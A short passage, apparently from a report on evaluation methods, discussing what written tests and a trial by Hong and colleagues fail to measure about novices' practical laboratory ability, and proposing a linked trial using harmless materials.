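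Written tests can't measure physical skill, access to materials or whether a novice notices that something has gone wrong. Hong and colleagues' trial tested much of this, but not as a single linked process. A trial that used harmless materials and linked the steps would fill part of that gap, though participants still wouldn't have to set up a laboratory or obtain supplies themselves.
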